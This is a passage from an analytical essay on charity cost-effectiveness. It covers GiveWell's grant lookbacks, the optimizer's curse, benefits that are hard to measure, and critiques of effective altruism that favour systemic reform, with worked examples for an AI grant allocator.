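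titotal doubts that this is enough, since GiveWell seems to treat each programme in isolation and ignore its own act of selection. In principle that isn't a problem. If every input really is a best guess that takes the prior into account, picking the highest result introduces no further bias. The difficulty is doing it consistently, and GiveWell found places where it hadn't. It had cut the estimated effect of nets by 59% for insecticide resistance in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, using averages of tests whose results in many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. It had also assumed that rotavirus causes 2% of deaths from diarrhoea among young children in Bihar, India, and 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria, although a trial in India found that the vaccine cut severe stomach infections by 54%.

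GiveWell admits that it doesn't know whether counting deworming at 13% brings the estimate closer to the truth.

### What happened to the grants

Reviews of past grants, which GiveWell calls lookbacks, offer a partial test. The figures below come from GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), its review of the chlorine dispensers, and its June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*.

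| Grant | Estimate when made | Later estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: cash for vaccinating children, Nigeria | 11x; 4,300 deaths averted | 25x; 7,900 deaths averted | Cost per child about $20, not $40 |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A, Nigeria | 24x; 2,200 deaths averted | 2x to 11x; 450 deaths averted | Less deficiency; more children got vitamin A anyway |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers, three countries | 7x | 5x in September 2025, before worse news on usage | Far fewer users |
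| Against Malaria Foundation: nets, DR Congo | About 25% fewer child deaths | About the same | |
| Results for Development: pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | | About as cost-effective as expected | |

Evidence Action installed as many chlorine dispensers as it had promised, and its own monitoring showed people using them about as often as expected. But a separate study in Kenya found much less chlorine in people's water. A follow-up survey suggested about 40% fewer users in Kenya than the monitoring had shown, and GiveWell provisionally assumed 25% fewer in Uganda and Malawi. These changes lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of the grant of about $65 million from 7x to 5x.

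That was still too high. GiveWell concluded from independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi that roughly 2 million people were using the dispensers, not 5 million (GiveWell, *Podcast Episode 25*, 2026). In June, it put usage at about a third of the original estimate. If nothing else in the model changed, the grant would be worth 2x to 3x. GiveWell has decided not to renew its funding in either country.

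GiveWell thinks five or six smaller problems together caused the gap. For example, staff judged the chlorine level by matching a water sample to a colour wheel. The reading depends on the light, and staff could lean towards the result they hoped for. They also may not have followed the rules on which households to visit. Six errors that each raise a figure by 20% will together roughly triple it. GiveWell had allowed for overcounting in 2022, but only by about 10%.

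Shrinking estimates to correct for random noise wouldn't have fixed this, because the errors ran in one direction and the charity's own staff did the measuring. The remedy was an independent survey, and GiveWell's recent water grants all include one.

By contrast, New Incentives' cost per child halved as it expanded, partly through economies of scale and its own efforts to save money, and partly because Nigeria's currency lost value. Alex Cohen, who leads GiveWell's work on lookbacks, recalled in the webinar that the original estimate had been close to the funding bar. A stricter penalty for uncertainty might well have led GiveWell to reject one of its better grants.

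The result for nets in Congo is less certain than "as expected" suggests. GiveWell compared children born just before and just after net campaigns, and in the webinar it estimated that child mortality fell by about 25%, well above the uncertain 16% it reported alongside its larger grant for Congo. In Tanzania, the share of clinics stocking the pneumonia drug amoxicillin rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government already wanted this. Stocks of comparable medicines outside the programme rose more slowly, which is some evidence that the grant helped.

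### The vitamin A revision

A revision can easily look like a bigger forecasting error than it was. GiveWell's earlier report, *Vitamin A Supplementation*, estimated that supplements cut child deaths by 4% to 12%, depending on the place, and GiveWell (2026) now estimates 1% to 11%. The change looks larger when measured from the 19% cut found in the original trials, but GiveWell never forecast 19%.

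Most of the trials took place 30 to 40 years ago, when more children were short of vitamin A and infectious diseases killed more of them. DEVTA, a later and very large trial in India, found a much smaller effect. GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2018) reported that adding it to the other trials brought the average reduction down to 12%. So some of the fall from 19% reflects lucky or flawed early results, and some reflects supplements having less effect now that deficiency and deaths from infection are less common. Shrinkage is meant to correct only the first. An allocator that treated the whole fall as noise would discount every old trial too heavily, including trials of treatments that work as well now as they did then.

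### Why five grants can't measure the bias

The optimizer's curse is a claim about averages, so a single grant's result can't confirm or refute it. Dividing each later estimate by the original gives roughly 2 for New Incentives, 1 for nets, 1 for pneumonia, a third for the dispensers and a fifth for vitamin A. The average is about 0.9, which would mean that GiveWell slightly overestimates its grants. But with five results this scattered, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from almost 0 to about 1.8, so GiveWell could be severely overestimating its grants on average or greatly underestimating them.

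Even that interval assumes a random sample, which these grants are not. GiveWell chose the first two because enough time had passed, the findings could inform upcoming decisions, and the grants were large or otherwise important. It then picked four cases for the webinar from a longer list. Choosing grants that bear on a pending decision may favour grants that somebody already doubted, and choosing cases to present to donors may favour a balanced mix of good and bad news.

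A lookback also compares an old estimate with a newer one, since nobody can count the children who would have died. It can correct the cost per child or the number of people using a dispenser. But it usually keeps the same assumptions about how much a vaccine or clean water reduces deaths, so an error in those assumptions affects both estimates and goes unnoticed. For chlorination, GiveWell's best guess is that the programme cut deaths among young children by 6%, with a range of 3% to 10%. The new estimates can also contain mistakes of their own. Twelve days after publishing its first lookbacks, GiveWell found an error that had understated the lives saved by all its funding for New Incentives, and raised that estimate from about 27,000 to 45,000.

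Lookbacks cover only funded grants, so they don't show which programmes GiveWell turned down because of bad luck. If luck pushes some programmes over the bar, it must also keep others below it, and New Incentives could easily have been one of those.

An allocator could collect better evidence from the start by recording each forecast with its uncertainty, choosing grants for review at random, and paying someone other than the charity to measure the results. If future grants vary as much as these five, it would need about 50 reviews to learn the average ratio to within 0.2. It could also fund a few programmes just below the bar, again chosen at random, which is the only direct way to find out whether the rejected programmes were really worse. Funding a 5x programme when the bar is 6x gives up a sixth of the good the money would have done.

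## Benefits that are hard to measure

Correcting for lucky errors only helps with benefits that somebody has tried to estimate. The streetlight objection is that quantified methods favour what is easy to measure over what matters. It is named after an old joke about a man who drops his keys in a dark park and looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, adapted the joke to criticise a statistical technique popular among economists. In his harsher version, researchers have some control over where the lamp points, but they let it point anywhere and then declare that whatever it lights up is what they wanted.

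Applied to aid, the objection combines three claims:

- Some goods have no number. DALYs and GiveWell's units leave out dignity, community and self-government, and wellbeing scales register them only if they change how satisfied people feel.
- Some benefits have a number but weak evidence. Good advice to a health ministry might save thousands of children, but a country has only one health ministry, so nobody can run a trial on it.
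- Some effects fall outside the period or group studied, as the gains to recipients' neighbours did before the Kenyan cash trial measured them.

### Hope and participation

Gabriel argues in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* that effective altruists' methods bias them towards certain kinds of aid. They started with public health because it has good information, and may have grown used to a standard of proof that other fields can't meet. When Gabriel was writing, all but one of the top charities recommended by GiveWell and Giving What We Can treated neglected tropical diseases, on which there are many trials. Campaigning groups that can't produce trials may lose both grants and reputation.

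In one case, Gabriel compares two national plans for HIV. The first spends everything on condoms, which prevent the most harm per dollar. The second spends 90% on condoms and 10% on drugs for people who already have the virus. Most of the governments and populations affected have rejected plans that leave the sick untreated. Gabriel suggests that people want to live in a society where they could hope for treatment if they fell ill. That hope benefits healthy people too, so a count of infections and patients doesn't include it.

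In an online discussion of their paper, Halstead and colleagues replied that if DALYs ignore hope, they are a poor measure of welfare, and a strict consequentialist should want a better one. This reply works for hope, since people could be surveyed about it, but less well for self-government, which people may value even when it makes them no happier.

In another case, villagers need a water and sanitation system. Contractors would build a better one, but the villagers could design and build their own with some help. Gabriel thinks an evaluator who judges the two systems on the day they are finished will choose the contractors. That evaluator would overlook the villagers' control over the project, the skills they gain, and the chance that they will look after something they built themselves.

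### What leaving a good out implies

Suppose a system built by contractors provides 10 years of healthy life per $1,000. A system built by the villagers provides 6, plus the value to them of having built it themselves. If the allocator leaves out this value, it ranks the contractors' system first, just as it would if it had set the value at zero. The villagers' system would rank first if the value were counted and came to more than 4 healthy years per $1,000.

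Few people have an intuition for a difference of 4 healthy years per $1,000, so the allocator should convert it into days of healthy life per person. If the project costs $50,000 and serves 400 people, the difference is 200 healthy years, or half a year each. Over ten years, that is about 18 days per person per year. The villagers can then say whether running their own water supply is worth that much to them.

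The contractors' system may have unmeasured benefits too, such as leaving the villagers free to farm instead of digging trenches. The unmeasured benefits of the villagers' system therefore have to exceed those of the contractors' system by more than 4 healthy years per $1,000, and an advocate for either system can easily list only the benefits of that one. Gabriel's point about maintenance could also close the gap, without any appeal to dignity. If the original figures assumed that both systems would last ten years, and the contractors' system breaks down for good after six, it also provides only 6 healthy years per $1,000.

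### What a trial shows about somewhere else

Even the measured 10 is less secure if it comes from a trial in another country. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, start from a simple model of the outcome for person *i*:

*Y*(*i*) = *β*(*i*)*T*(*i*) + other causes

Here *T* is 1 for people who get the programme and 0 for everyone else, and *β*(*i*) is the programme's effect on that person. Nobody can observe *β*(*i*), because no one both gets the programme and goes without it. But subtracting the control group's average outcome from the treated group's gives:

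average *β* + (difference between the groups in other causes)

Trials are useful because random assignment makes the second term zero on average over many repetitions, even if the researchers don't know what the other causes are. In any single trial, the term can still be far from zero, especially if the sample is small. The average *β* also describes only the people who took part.

A programme's effect on each person, *β*, also depends on what Deaton and Cartwright call support factors, the conditions the programme needs to work. Paying parents to take their children to a clinic can't improve health where there is no working clinic. In 29 estimates from various countries, the effect of conditional cash transfers on school attendance ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38.

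An allocator can adjust for support factors it knows about. Suppose a programme raises attendance by 12 points in villages with a school nearby and by 2 points elsewhere. If half the villages in the trial had a school nearby, the average effect was 7 points. In a district where only a tenth of villages have one, the allocator should expect 3 points. The adjustment works only if the researchers recorded the factors that mattered and the programme operates the same way in both places.

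Other problems appear when a programme grows or becomes permanent. A better way of using fertiliser may raise the income of the cocoa farmers in a trial, but if every cocoa farmer adopts it, the price may fall so far that they all earn less. In American experiments that guaranteed people a minimum income for a few years, participants had a reason to take time off while the scheme lasted and earn more afterwards. A permanent scheme wouldn't give them that reason. Government programmes also tend to show smaller effects than those run by charities or academics.

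Deaton and Cartwright criticise league tables that ignore local conditions. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials on poverty, listed deworming in Kenya at 11.91 extra years of schooling per $100 and secondary scholarships in Ghana at 0.17. That helps a donor who can pay for deworming in Kenya, but it doesn't show that deworming in Ghana would add more schooling per dollar than scholarships there. An AI allocator that collects results from published tables could easily make the mistake of assuming it would. GiveWell already adjusts trial results for local conditions. For example, it lowers its estimate of the effect of mosquito nets to account for insecticide resistance. So this part of the objection applies mostly to people who copy trial results without adjusting them.

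### Judgement, speculative grants and rough numbers

Halstead and colleagues deny that effective altruism is tied to randomised trials. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, agrees that relying on trials alone would be naïve, and lists regressions, surveys and simple fact-finding among the alternatives. These replies answer a charge about effective altruism's principles, but Gabriel objected largely to which charities get recommended. Gabriel and McElwee (2019), in *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, note that effective altruists accept low confidence when they work on preventing human extinction, where the stakes are enormous, but tend to choose modest benefits they are confident about when they work on poverty. As a result, effective altruists may miss ways of reducing poverty that have larger benefits but somewhat weaker evidence.

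Funders also make speculative grants based on their own judgement. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, said it was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. It argues that an idea with strong evidence, expert consensus and obvious appeal probably already has plenty of money. With a funding bar of 6x, a grant with a 10% chance of success has to be worth 60x if it succeeds. If the true chance is 3%, it has to be worth 200x, and no funder can tell 3% from 10% after a handful of grants. Speculative grants can fund programmes with weak evidence, but they don't help with benefits that have no numerical estimate, because the funder still has to decide what success would be worth.

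Shrinkage makes it harder for programmes with weak evidence to get funded. Suppose a programme is truly worth 10x and its estimate is exactly right. If the prior is 3x and the evidence is so noisy that the allocator keeps only a fifth of the difference between the estimate and the prior, the corrected estimate is 4.4x. Even if the correction is right on average, this programme misses the bar, and without a grant it may never produce the evidence that would have raised its estimate.

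The best reply to the streetlight objection is that a rough estimate of a benefit can be better than leaving it out, which counts it as zero. GiveWell includes such an estimate for nets in Uganda, where a catch-all line for other benefits adds 38%. People can also challenge a written estimate more easily than an omission. The danger is that whoever supplies the estimate can choose a number that puts a favourite programme ahead. An allocator that credits one project with 4 healthy years per $1,000 for participation should apply the same reasoning to every project that involves participation.

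### Pneumonia treatment in Tanzania

GiveWell's support for pneumonia treatment in Tanzania shows how these replies work in practice. Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell recommended about $13 million for Results for Development, which first bought amoxicillin tablets for children and later advised the government on forecasting and buying them. The share of facilities stocking the drug rose from 48% to 90% between March 2017 and March 2022.

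GiveWell doesn't know how many facilities had the drug before its first shipment arrived in December 2016. It could have delayed the shipment to do a survey, but thought this unethical when supplies were critically low. It therefore uses the supply of other medicines as its main evidence of what would have happened anyway, and the estimate depends on which medicine it picks.

| Comparison medicine | Period | Change in its stock rate (percentage points) | Change for amoxicillin tablets (percentage points) |
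|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trimoxazole, another antibiotic | March 2017 to March 2022 | +19 | +42 |
| Zinc with rehydration salts | May 2020 to March 2022 | −10 | +10 |
| Iron and folic acid | May 2020 to March 2022 | +14 | +10 |
| Paracetamol | May 2020 to March 2022 | +37 | +10 |

Zinc with rehydration salts is arguably the fairest comparison, because it also lost outside funding when a UNICEF contract ended in 2016. But GiveWell didn't choose it in advance, and the grant looks better when compared against it than against the other medicines. The government could also buy zinc and salts separately, so it may have had less reason to restock the combined packs.

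GiveWell now puts the grants at 9x, up from 5x when it made them, with a 25th-to-75th percentile range of 2x to 13x. The estimate is proportional to the gap between what happened and what would have happened without the grants. If the true gap is half as large as GiveWell thinks, 9x becomes 4.5x, which is below the 2026 bar. Having the drug in stock is also only a step towards saving children. As Results for Development's *Increasing Access to Life Saving Pneumonia Medicines in Tanzania* explains, health workers still have to diagnose pneumonia correctly and prescribe the drug, and in 2016 there was no robust data on how well they did so. In its review, GiveWell didn't revisit its assumptions about how much the drug reduces deaths.

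The estimate leaves out at least one benefit. A ministry official, speaking to GiveWell without Results for Development present, said the advisers had also helped the government forecast its needs for HIV and malaria supplies. To raise the estimate from 4.5x to the bar of 6x, that help would have to be worth as much as averting roughly 500 child deaths. Better forecasting in a country as large as Tanzania might be worth that much, but nobody has measured it.

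These grants show that GiveWell will fund work without a trial. It has recommended about $120 million for advisory programmes since 2019, though that is less than a third of what it directed to all programmes in its 2025 reporting year. The reply about expert judgement is weaker. Before GiveWell reviewed five of these programmes, it had visited only one of them. For three, including the one in Tanzania, it hadn't spoken to anyone in the relevant ministry before making the grant, so it relied on the charity's account of what the government needed.

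The rough estimate was more useful because it shows how much the result depends on what the government would have done alone, although a range of 2x to 13x can't settle whether the grants were worth making. GiveWell plans to spend less time on detailed models of advisory grants and more on each charity's track record and relationship with the government. That is reasonable for programmes that rarely go to plan, but outsiders will find it harder to check a judgement about a relationship than a spreadsheet.

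### Missing records and proxies

An AI allocator relies mostly on information that somebody has digitised or published. A village committee that settles disputes over water may leave no records. Existing records can also mislead. Tanzania's health ministry used to forecast demand for amoxicillin from the amount its facilities had dispensed. A facility with an empty shelf dispenses nothing, so a shortage looked like a lack of need. After Results for Development helped add estimates of population and pneumonia rates, the forecast rose by 35%, according to GiveWell. An AI system trained only on dispensing records would repeat the ministry's mistake. If it also controlled deliveries, each shortage would lower the next delivery and cause another shortage.

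Surveys have similar gaps. GiveWell staff who shadowed surveyors in Uganda and Nigeria saw them working long days under time pressure, which made them more likely to skip hard-to-reach households. Programmes probably miss the same households. If a programme reaches 90% of the 800 households near a road and 40% of the 200 far from one, its true coverage is 80%, but a survey that skips the remote households will report 90%.

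The problem gets worse when the allocator is told to maximise such a figure. A proxy is a measure used in place of a goal, such as the share of facilities with a drug in stock in place of the number of children treated. Improving the proxy often improves the goal at first. But an allocator that searches hard for ways to raise the proxy will also find some that don't help the goal or even harm it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Unlike the optimizer's curse, it can happen without random error, because the allocator's own actions can weaken the link between the proxy and the goal.

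Suppose an allocator has 400 packs of amoxicillin a month for a hospital that needs 400 packs and ten village clinics that each treat about 10 children. If it sends 10 packs to each clinic and 300 to the hospital, nearly 400 children get treatment, but about half the clinics run out in any given month because demand varies. If it sends 20 packs to each clinic and 200 to the hospital, almost no clinics run out and the share of facilities in stock rises from about 45% to 91%, but only about 300 children get treatment. A facility could also stay in stock with fewer packs by refusing to give out its last one.

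Crary objects that human evaluators have pressed animal charities to change their missions to suit the evaluators' metrics. An AI allocator that scores thousands of charities could put the same pressure on all of them at once.

AI can also help check the figures. GiveWell has trained an AI model that, with human oversight, catches errors in its cost-effectiveness analyses that staff used to look for by hand. It has had less success using AI to find weaknesses in its research. One possible reason is that a missing benefit can't be found by checking what is in the spreadsheet, as a wrong formula can.

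### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to list the main omissions beside each estimate and state which option each one favours, but readers soon learn to ignore a standard paragraph about dignity and community. A break-even figure is harder to ignore, so the allocator should report that the villagers' system is the better choice if control over it is worth more than 18 healthy days per person per year.

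The allocator's owner could also set a range for each unmeasured good, as it would for moral weights. If the range for participation is 1 to 3 healthy years per $1,000, the contractors win, because the whole range is below the break-even value of 4. If the range is 2 to 8, it includes the break-even value, so a person should decide. If the ranges were wide, people would have to make most decisions, while narrow ranges would bring back the overconfidence that ranges were meant to prevent. Charities would learn to describe their work in whatever terms earn credit, so the owner would need to ask the villagers whether they really had control.

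Field visits can reveal things that no dataset contains. In Liberia, GiveWell expected official registers to start recording whether pregnant women with syphilis got treatment. The government programme in charge of the testing register objected, because women were usually treated in a different part of the facility and staff would often have left the entry blank. GiveWell thinks a visit to a few facilities could have revealed the problem beforehand. If a visit costs $15,000, that is 0.25% of a $6 million grant but 30% of a $50,000 one, so small projects would need a phone call or a local visitor instead. Hosts may also be polite to a visiting funder, which is a good reason to meet officials without the charity present.

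A funder can also reserve part of the budget for programmes that the allocator can't score accurately. Open Philanthropy called a version of this "giving to learn", since a funder sometimes has to make grants to find out what opportunities exist. Suppose an allocator with $100 million and a bar of 6x reserves $10 million, and the reserved grants turn out to be worth only 3x on average. It loses 5% of the good it could have done that year. If one of those grants leads to a programme worth 12x that can use another $10 million the next year, the gain is twice the loss. But the reserve has to pay for surveys as well as programmes, or the funder won't know which grant succeeded. Somebody other than the allocator should choose the grants, because a system that picks them by its usual score will spend the reserve on the same kinds of programme as the rest of the budget.

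## Aid programmes against political and institutional reform

Campaigns for political reform are obvious candidates for such a reserve, though many critics think they deserve far more. In 2018 the World Health Organization certified Paraguay as free of malaria and credited government policy. *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (Lechterman 2020) uses cases like this to argue that malaria persists elsewhere because public institutions have failed, and that mosquito nets do little to repair them.

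Critics who raise the systemic change objection start from this thought but draw different conclusions from it. Some think a campaign for a working health service would avert more deaths than handing out bed nets, and that effective altruists have overlooked it. Others think free services from charities make the state's own services worse. Still others think people in rich countries must help to end unjust arrangements even where bed nets would do more good. One person can hold all three views, but each calls for a different response from an allocator.

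### Reform as an overlooked option

Reform could bring very large gains. Gabriel cites estimates that trade protection costs people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year and illicit financial flows another $25 billion. Lechterman writes that China's farm reforms are credited with lifting 800 million people out of poverty since the early 1980s, and that good institutions tend to sustain themselves and so benefit later generations too. Crooked Timber doubts that outside charity was a main cause of South Korea's escape from poverty, and thinks the same is true for many of the billions of people who have left extreme poverty in the past half century.

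The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of a book by MacAskill, complains that effective altruism "leaves everything just as it is". She accepts that its principles don't require this, since a movement committed to doing the most good might turn out to support anti-capitalist revolution, and some members already campaign on immigration and factory farming. But she asks how anyone could calculate the value of a would-be revolutionary's efforts, when nobody can put a value or a probability on an unrecognisably different world. By contrast, when MacAskill helped an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics, he could use the record of students on the same course who had political ambitions, about one in thirty of whom had become members of Parliament. From this he valued the student's attempt at £8 million.

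The best-known reply, the philosopher Brian Berkey's *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017), argues that effective altruists' own principles already require them to support reform if it does more good. Berkey allows that they may all need to spend most of their time and money on it. They can't reject reform just because it is unlikely to succeed, since they accept low odds of success when they try to prevent human extinction.

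Berkey is right that the rule of most benefit per dollar doesn't exclude reform, but people who follow it may still fail to look for reform properly. Crary points out that in 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates charities by effective altruist principles, recommended eight groups that work on farmed animals, and six of them mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator said it was more confident about the short-term effects of such work than about the long-term effects of trying to change the system.

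Antonin Broi argues in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that effective altruists usually assume diminishing returns, so they start with the cheapest opportunities. This works for vaccines but can fail for a campaign that achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size.

Broi illustrates this with a two-player game. Suppose two donors each choose between direct aid and a reform campaign. If both fund the campaign, it succeeds and does 2 units of good. If both fund aid, they do 1 unit. If they split, the campaign fails and the aid does 0.6. A donor who expects the other to fund aid does best by funding aid too, so both can reason sensibly and still achieve only half of the possible good. With these numbers, joining the campaign does more good in expectation if the chance that the other donor will join exceeds about 22%.

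Broi adapted the game from Dietz, who blames such failures on the principle that each person should do the most good individually. Srinivasan similarly calls effective altruism "profoundly individualistic". Broi answers that effective altruists can and often do talk to each other, and that they are more likely to fail because they never ask what their combined money could achieve.

Broi also thinks this argument is limited, because donors rarely know how much money a reform needs. Suppose passing a law could require any amount of campaign spending up to $100 million, with every amount equally likely. Each extra million then adds the same one percentage point to the chance of success. Rising returns matter only if donors have good reason to think a small campaign is hopeless. For example, if the law needs at least $50 million, a donor with $10 million should save up or find partners.

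Critics also disagree about which reforms would help. Timothy Syme (2019), in *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, develops a socialist version of the objection but regards it as mainly about evidence, arguing that effective altruists give too little weight to speculative analysis of how societies work. A commenter replied that the economist Lant Pritchett makes a similar complaint from the opposite side, and that human welfare has risen more since 1950 than in all earlier history. Syme answered that nobody can test how a socialist history would have gone. The commenter accepted this but still thought the chance that socialism would have done better was below 1%. For an allocator, this is worse than not knowing a campaign's chances, because the two camps disagree about whether success would do good or harm, so an instruction to "fund systemic change" is too vague to follow.

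### Charities that weaken public services

The political scientist Emily Clough argues in *Effective altruism's political blind spot* (2015) that randomised trials often miss how a charity affects the state services around it. A trial can show that a charity's clinic helps its own patients without detecting that the public clinic down the road is getting worse. In *The Inadequacy of Resources Without Reform* (2018), Clough sets out the case of critics who say that the people who suffer are often the most disadvantaged, and that the state is still the main provider of basic services for the poor in most countries.

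Aid could weaken pressure for reform if, as Kissel says in a passage Broi quotes, the poor people who care most about quality, and who would otherwise lobby the government, are the first to move to the charity. Suppose 100 families use a public clinic and 15 of them do nearly all the complaining. If a charity attracts those 15, the other 85 are left with a clinic that hardly anyone presses to improve. The public clinic's decline would also make the charity look better in a study comparing the two clinics' patients, because it would widen the gap between them. Broi adds that cheap aid may make later reform more costly.

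The best direct evidence comes from rural Uganda, where Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2025), in *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity*, studied the arrival of a charity that provides basic healthcare. Its arrival reduced the number of government health workers and the services they provided, mostly because the charity hired those workers itself where skilled people were scarce. Where skilled people were easier to find, it hired someone else and added to the government's service. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, gives more detail:

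| Village before the charity arrived | What the charity did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Had a government health worker | Hired that worker | Healthcare and infant mortality got worse |
| Had a government health worker | Hired a second person | Health improved |
| Had no government health worker | Hired someone | Health improved, but more village schools closed and attendance fell |

In villages that already had a government worker, the charity hired that worker about half the time.

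These results show that a charity can damage public services by taking their staff rather than by making citizens give up on politics. An allocator can easily act on this by asking whom a charity plans to hire and refusing to fund one that would take a village's only nurse. A programme that mostly buys bed nets should do less of this damage than one that runs clinics.

The effect on political pressure is harder to measure. For example, $10 million of nets might avert 2,000 deaths in a region where the public health service averts 10,000 a year. If the nets also made that service 5% less effective for four years, the extra deaths would cancel the benefit. This could happen, and GiveWell's deduction for displaced funding doesn't cover it, because it counts only other funders' money. *Effective altruism's blind spot*, a commentary on cash transfers and bed nets, argues that effective altruists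 systematically underestimate unintended harms. But pressure on the state doesn't always produce a service. GiveWell thinks most of Congo's provinces would have had no net campaign without its grant.

Syme suspects that charity does a broader harm by helping to preserve a norm it relies on, that what people do with their money is nobody else's business. The commenter replied that, for the argument to hold, a $1 million donation for nets would have to do more harm than about 200 deaths, which seemed highly implausible. Syme agreed that the argument was conjecture.

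Berkey's reply works here in principle, since an allocator that maximises benefit should subtract any harm its aid does. In practice, the allocator has an estimate of the deaths averted but no estimate of the political harm, so it will usually subtract nothing.

Lechterman takes a stronger claim from the philosopher Mathias Risse: the conditions for development can only emerge from within a country. Risse would mostly limit outsiders to analysis, technical help and training for local reformers, with exceptions such as disaster relief. If Risse is right, foreign funding for a political campaign is in doubt as well as foreign funding for nets.

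### A duty to reform whatever the yield

Crary rejects the reply that effective altruists can add reform to their list of options. Movements for justice try to change a society's norms, and Crary thinks it is confused to judge them by their causal effects, as one might judge a drug. Crary's examples include vegan groups that work through churches and local markets in Black and brown neighbourhoods of the United States. Lechterman offers a different reason to put reform first. If much of the wealth of rich countries comes from injustice, its owners are repaying a debt when they give it to the poor, and they must also change the institutions that enriched them.

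Berkey objects that, on this view, a campaign's shrinking chance of success wouldn't weaken the reasons to support it. Suppose two campaigns oppose the same unjust law, one with a 10% chance of success and the other with a 0.01% chance. Nearly everyone would fund the first, which is hard to explain if yield doesn't matter. Berkey also points out that global reforms take so long that they would mostly benefit people other than today's poor, so respect for today's poor can't require a donor to choose reform over helping them.

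Crary also appeals to results, predicting that only campaigners who understand the political forces behind factory farms can be "more than accidentally effective". An allocator could try to test this prediction.

Berkey's argument doesn't rule out the more modest claim that yield matters but isn't all that matters. An owner who accepts this claim could reserve money for just causes with poor prospects, but should know how many deaths the money could have averted elsewhere. If direct aid averts a death for $5,000, every $1 million moved from it to a hopeless campaign means 200 more deaths.

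### A campaign that needs a 1% chance

Suppose an allocator has $10 million. Direct aid would avert 2,000 deaths at $5,000 each, while a campaign for better public health policy would avert 200,000 if it succeeded. The campaign breaks even if it raises the chance of reform by 2,000 ÷ 200,000, or one percentage point. If the reform already had a 30% chance, the campaign would only have to raise it to 31%, so the reform's passage would be weak evidence that the money helped.

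The break-even figure depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. Suppose the reform would prevent 20,000 deaths a year for ten years, for a total of 200,000, but would have passed four years later without the campaign. The campaign then prevents only 80,000 deaths, and it needs a 2.5% chance of success to break even. If it also has a 2% chance of provoking a backlash that causes 20,000 deaths, it needs a 3% chance of success.

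It is also hard to tell a 0.3% chance of success from a 3% chance. At 0.3% the campaign averts 600 deaths on average, far fewer than direct aid, and at 3% it averts 6,000. If thirty similar campaigns each had a 3% chance, there would be about a 40% chance that all of them failed, so thirty failures would be only weak evidence against the 3% estimate. It would take about 100 failures in a row to make 3% look unlikely. At $10 million each, those campaigns would cost $1 billion, and no two political campaigns are similar enough to treat as repeats of each other.

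An allocator can still make a decision without knowing which figure is right. If it thinks 0.3% and 3% are equally likely, the average is 1.65%, and the campaign averts an expected 3,300 deaths. Direct aid is the better choice only if the allocator is at least 74% confident in the lower figure. But that confidence is a guess, and an allocator that looks through hundreds of campaigns will tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated. Crary (2024) says that effective altruists lack the means to judge justice movements ineffective, which would also leave them unable to judge such movements effective.

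Past campaigns offer a little evidence. According to Lechterman, the philosopher Peter Singer's main example is an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers. Singer compared the campaign's cost with the rise in farm spending and estimated a one-year return of 580%. But this is a single campaign, chosen because it succeeded. If only one such campaign in ten works, $10 of campaigning redirects $5.80 of public money on average. Redirecting public money also does less good than adding to it. If the government would otherwise have spent the money on something 80% as useful, each redirected dollar achieves only 20 cents' worth of extra good.

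Lechterman notes that the next budget could have reversed the decision. A defeat, though, might have strengthened an international norm that a country's oil belongs to its people. Lechterman also thinks Oxfam won because of the reputation and local partnerships it had built over decades, and a campaign's budget doesn't include those costs.

The political scientist Steven Teles, whose work Lechterman draws on, compared American funders from the 1970s to the 2000s. Liberal funders increasingly demanded measurable results, while conservative funders supported organisations over the long term and let them adapt. Teles thinks this difference helps explain why conservatives came to dominate the public agenda. The comparison covers only two movements, which also differed in many other ways. But if Teles is right, an allocator that scores each campaign separately and drops the low scorers will be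 bad at funding politics. Gabriel similarly observes that abolitionists and civil rights campaigners kept to one goal when their chances worsened, whereas effective altruists change priorities as the evidence changes.

Heavy political spending can also fail. A political action committee set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon with ties to effective altruism, but Flynn lost the primary. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022).

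None of this allows anyone to tell a 0.3% chance from a 3% chance. People with local knowledge can make cruder distinctions, for example between a bill that is three votes short and one that no legislator will sponsor. An allocator should therefore state the break-even chance and the facts that bear on it, and should not present an estimate such as 1.2% as a measurement.

### Private money and democratic equality

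Lechterman supports much of the case for reform but thinks private money in politics creates a problem that grows as campaigns become more effective. In a fair debate, people set aside advantages unrelated to the merits of their case. On Lechterman's view, a rich donor who drowns out poorer opponents treats them as obstacles rather than equals, even if the donor is right about the policy. This wrongs them in much the same way as someone with a loud voice wrongs others by shouting them down at a town meeting.

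Lechterman's example is American school reform. For nearly two decades, a group of large foundations used lobbying, conditional grants and new schools to promote competition and performance measures in public education. Surveys found that ordinary people were much less likely than the wealthy to support market-based reforms, but opponents had far less money and organisation than the foundations. Lechterman worries more about campaigns in other countries, because the people who have to live with the results have even less money to respond.

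This objection is weaker for some campaigns than for others. A European donor who campaigns against European tariffs is a citizen taking part in their own country's politics, and the African farmers those tariffs harm have no vote there. Speaking up for them arguably makes the debate more equal. A foreign donor who campaigns to change Ghana's budget has no such defence, even if the new budget would be better.

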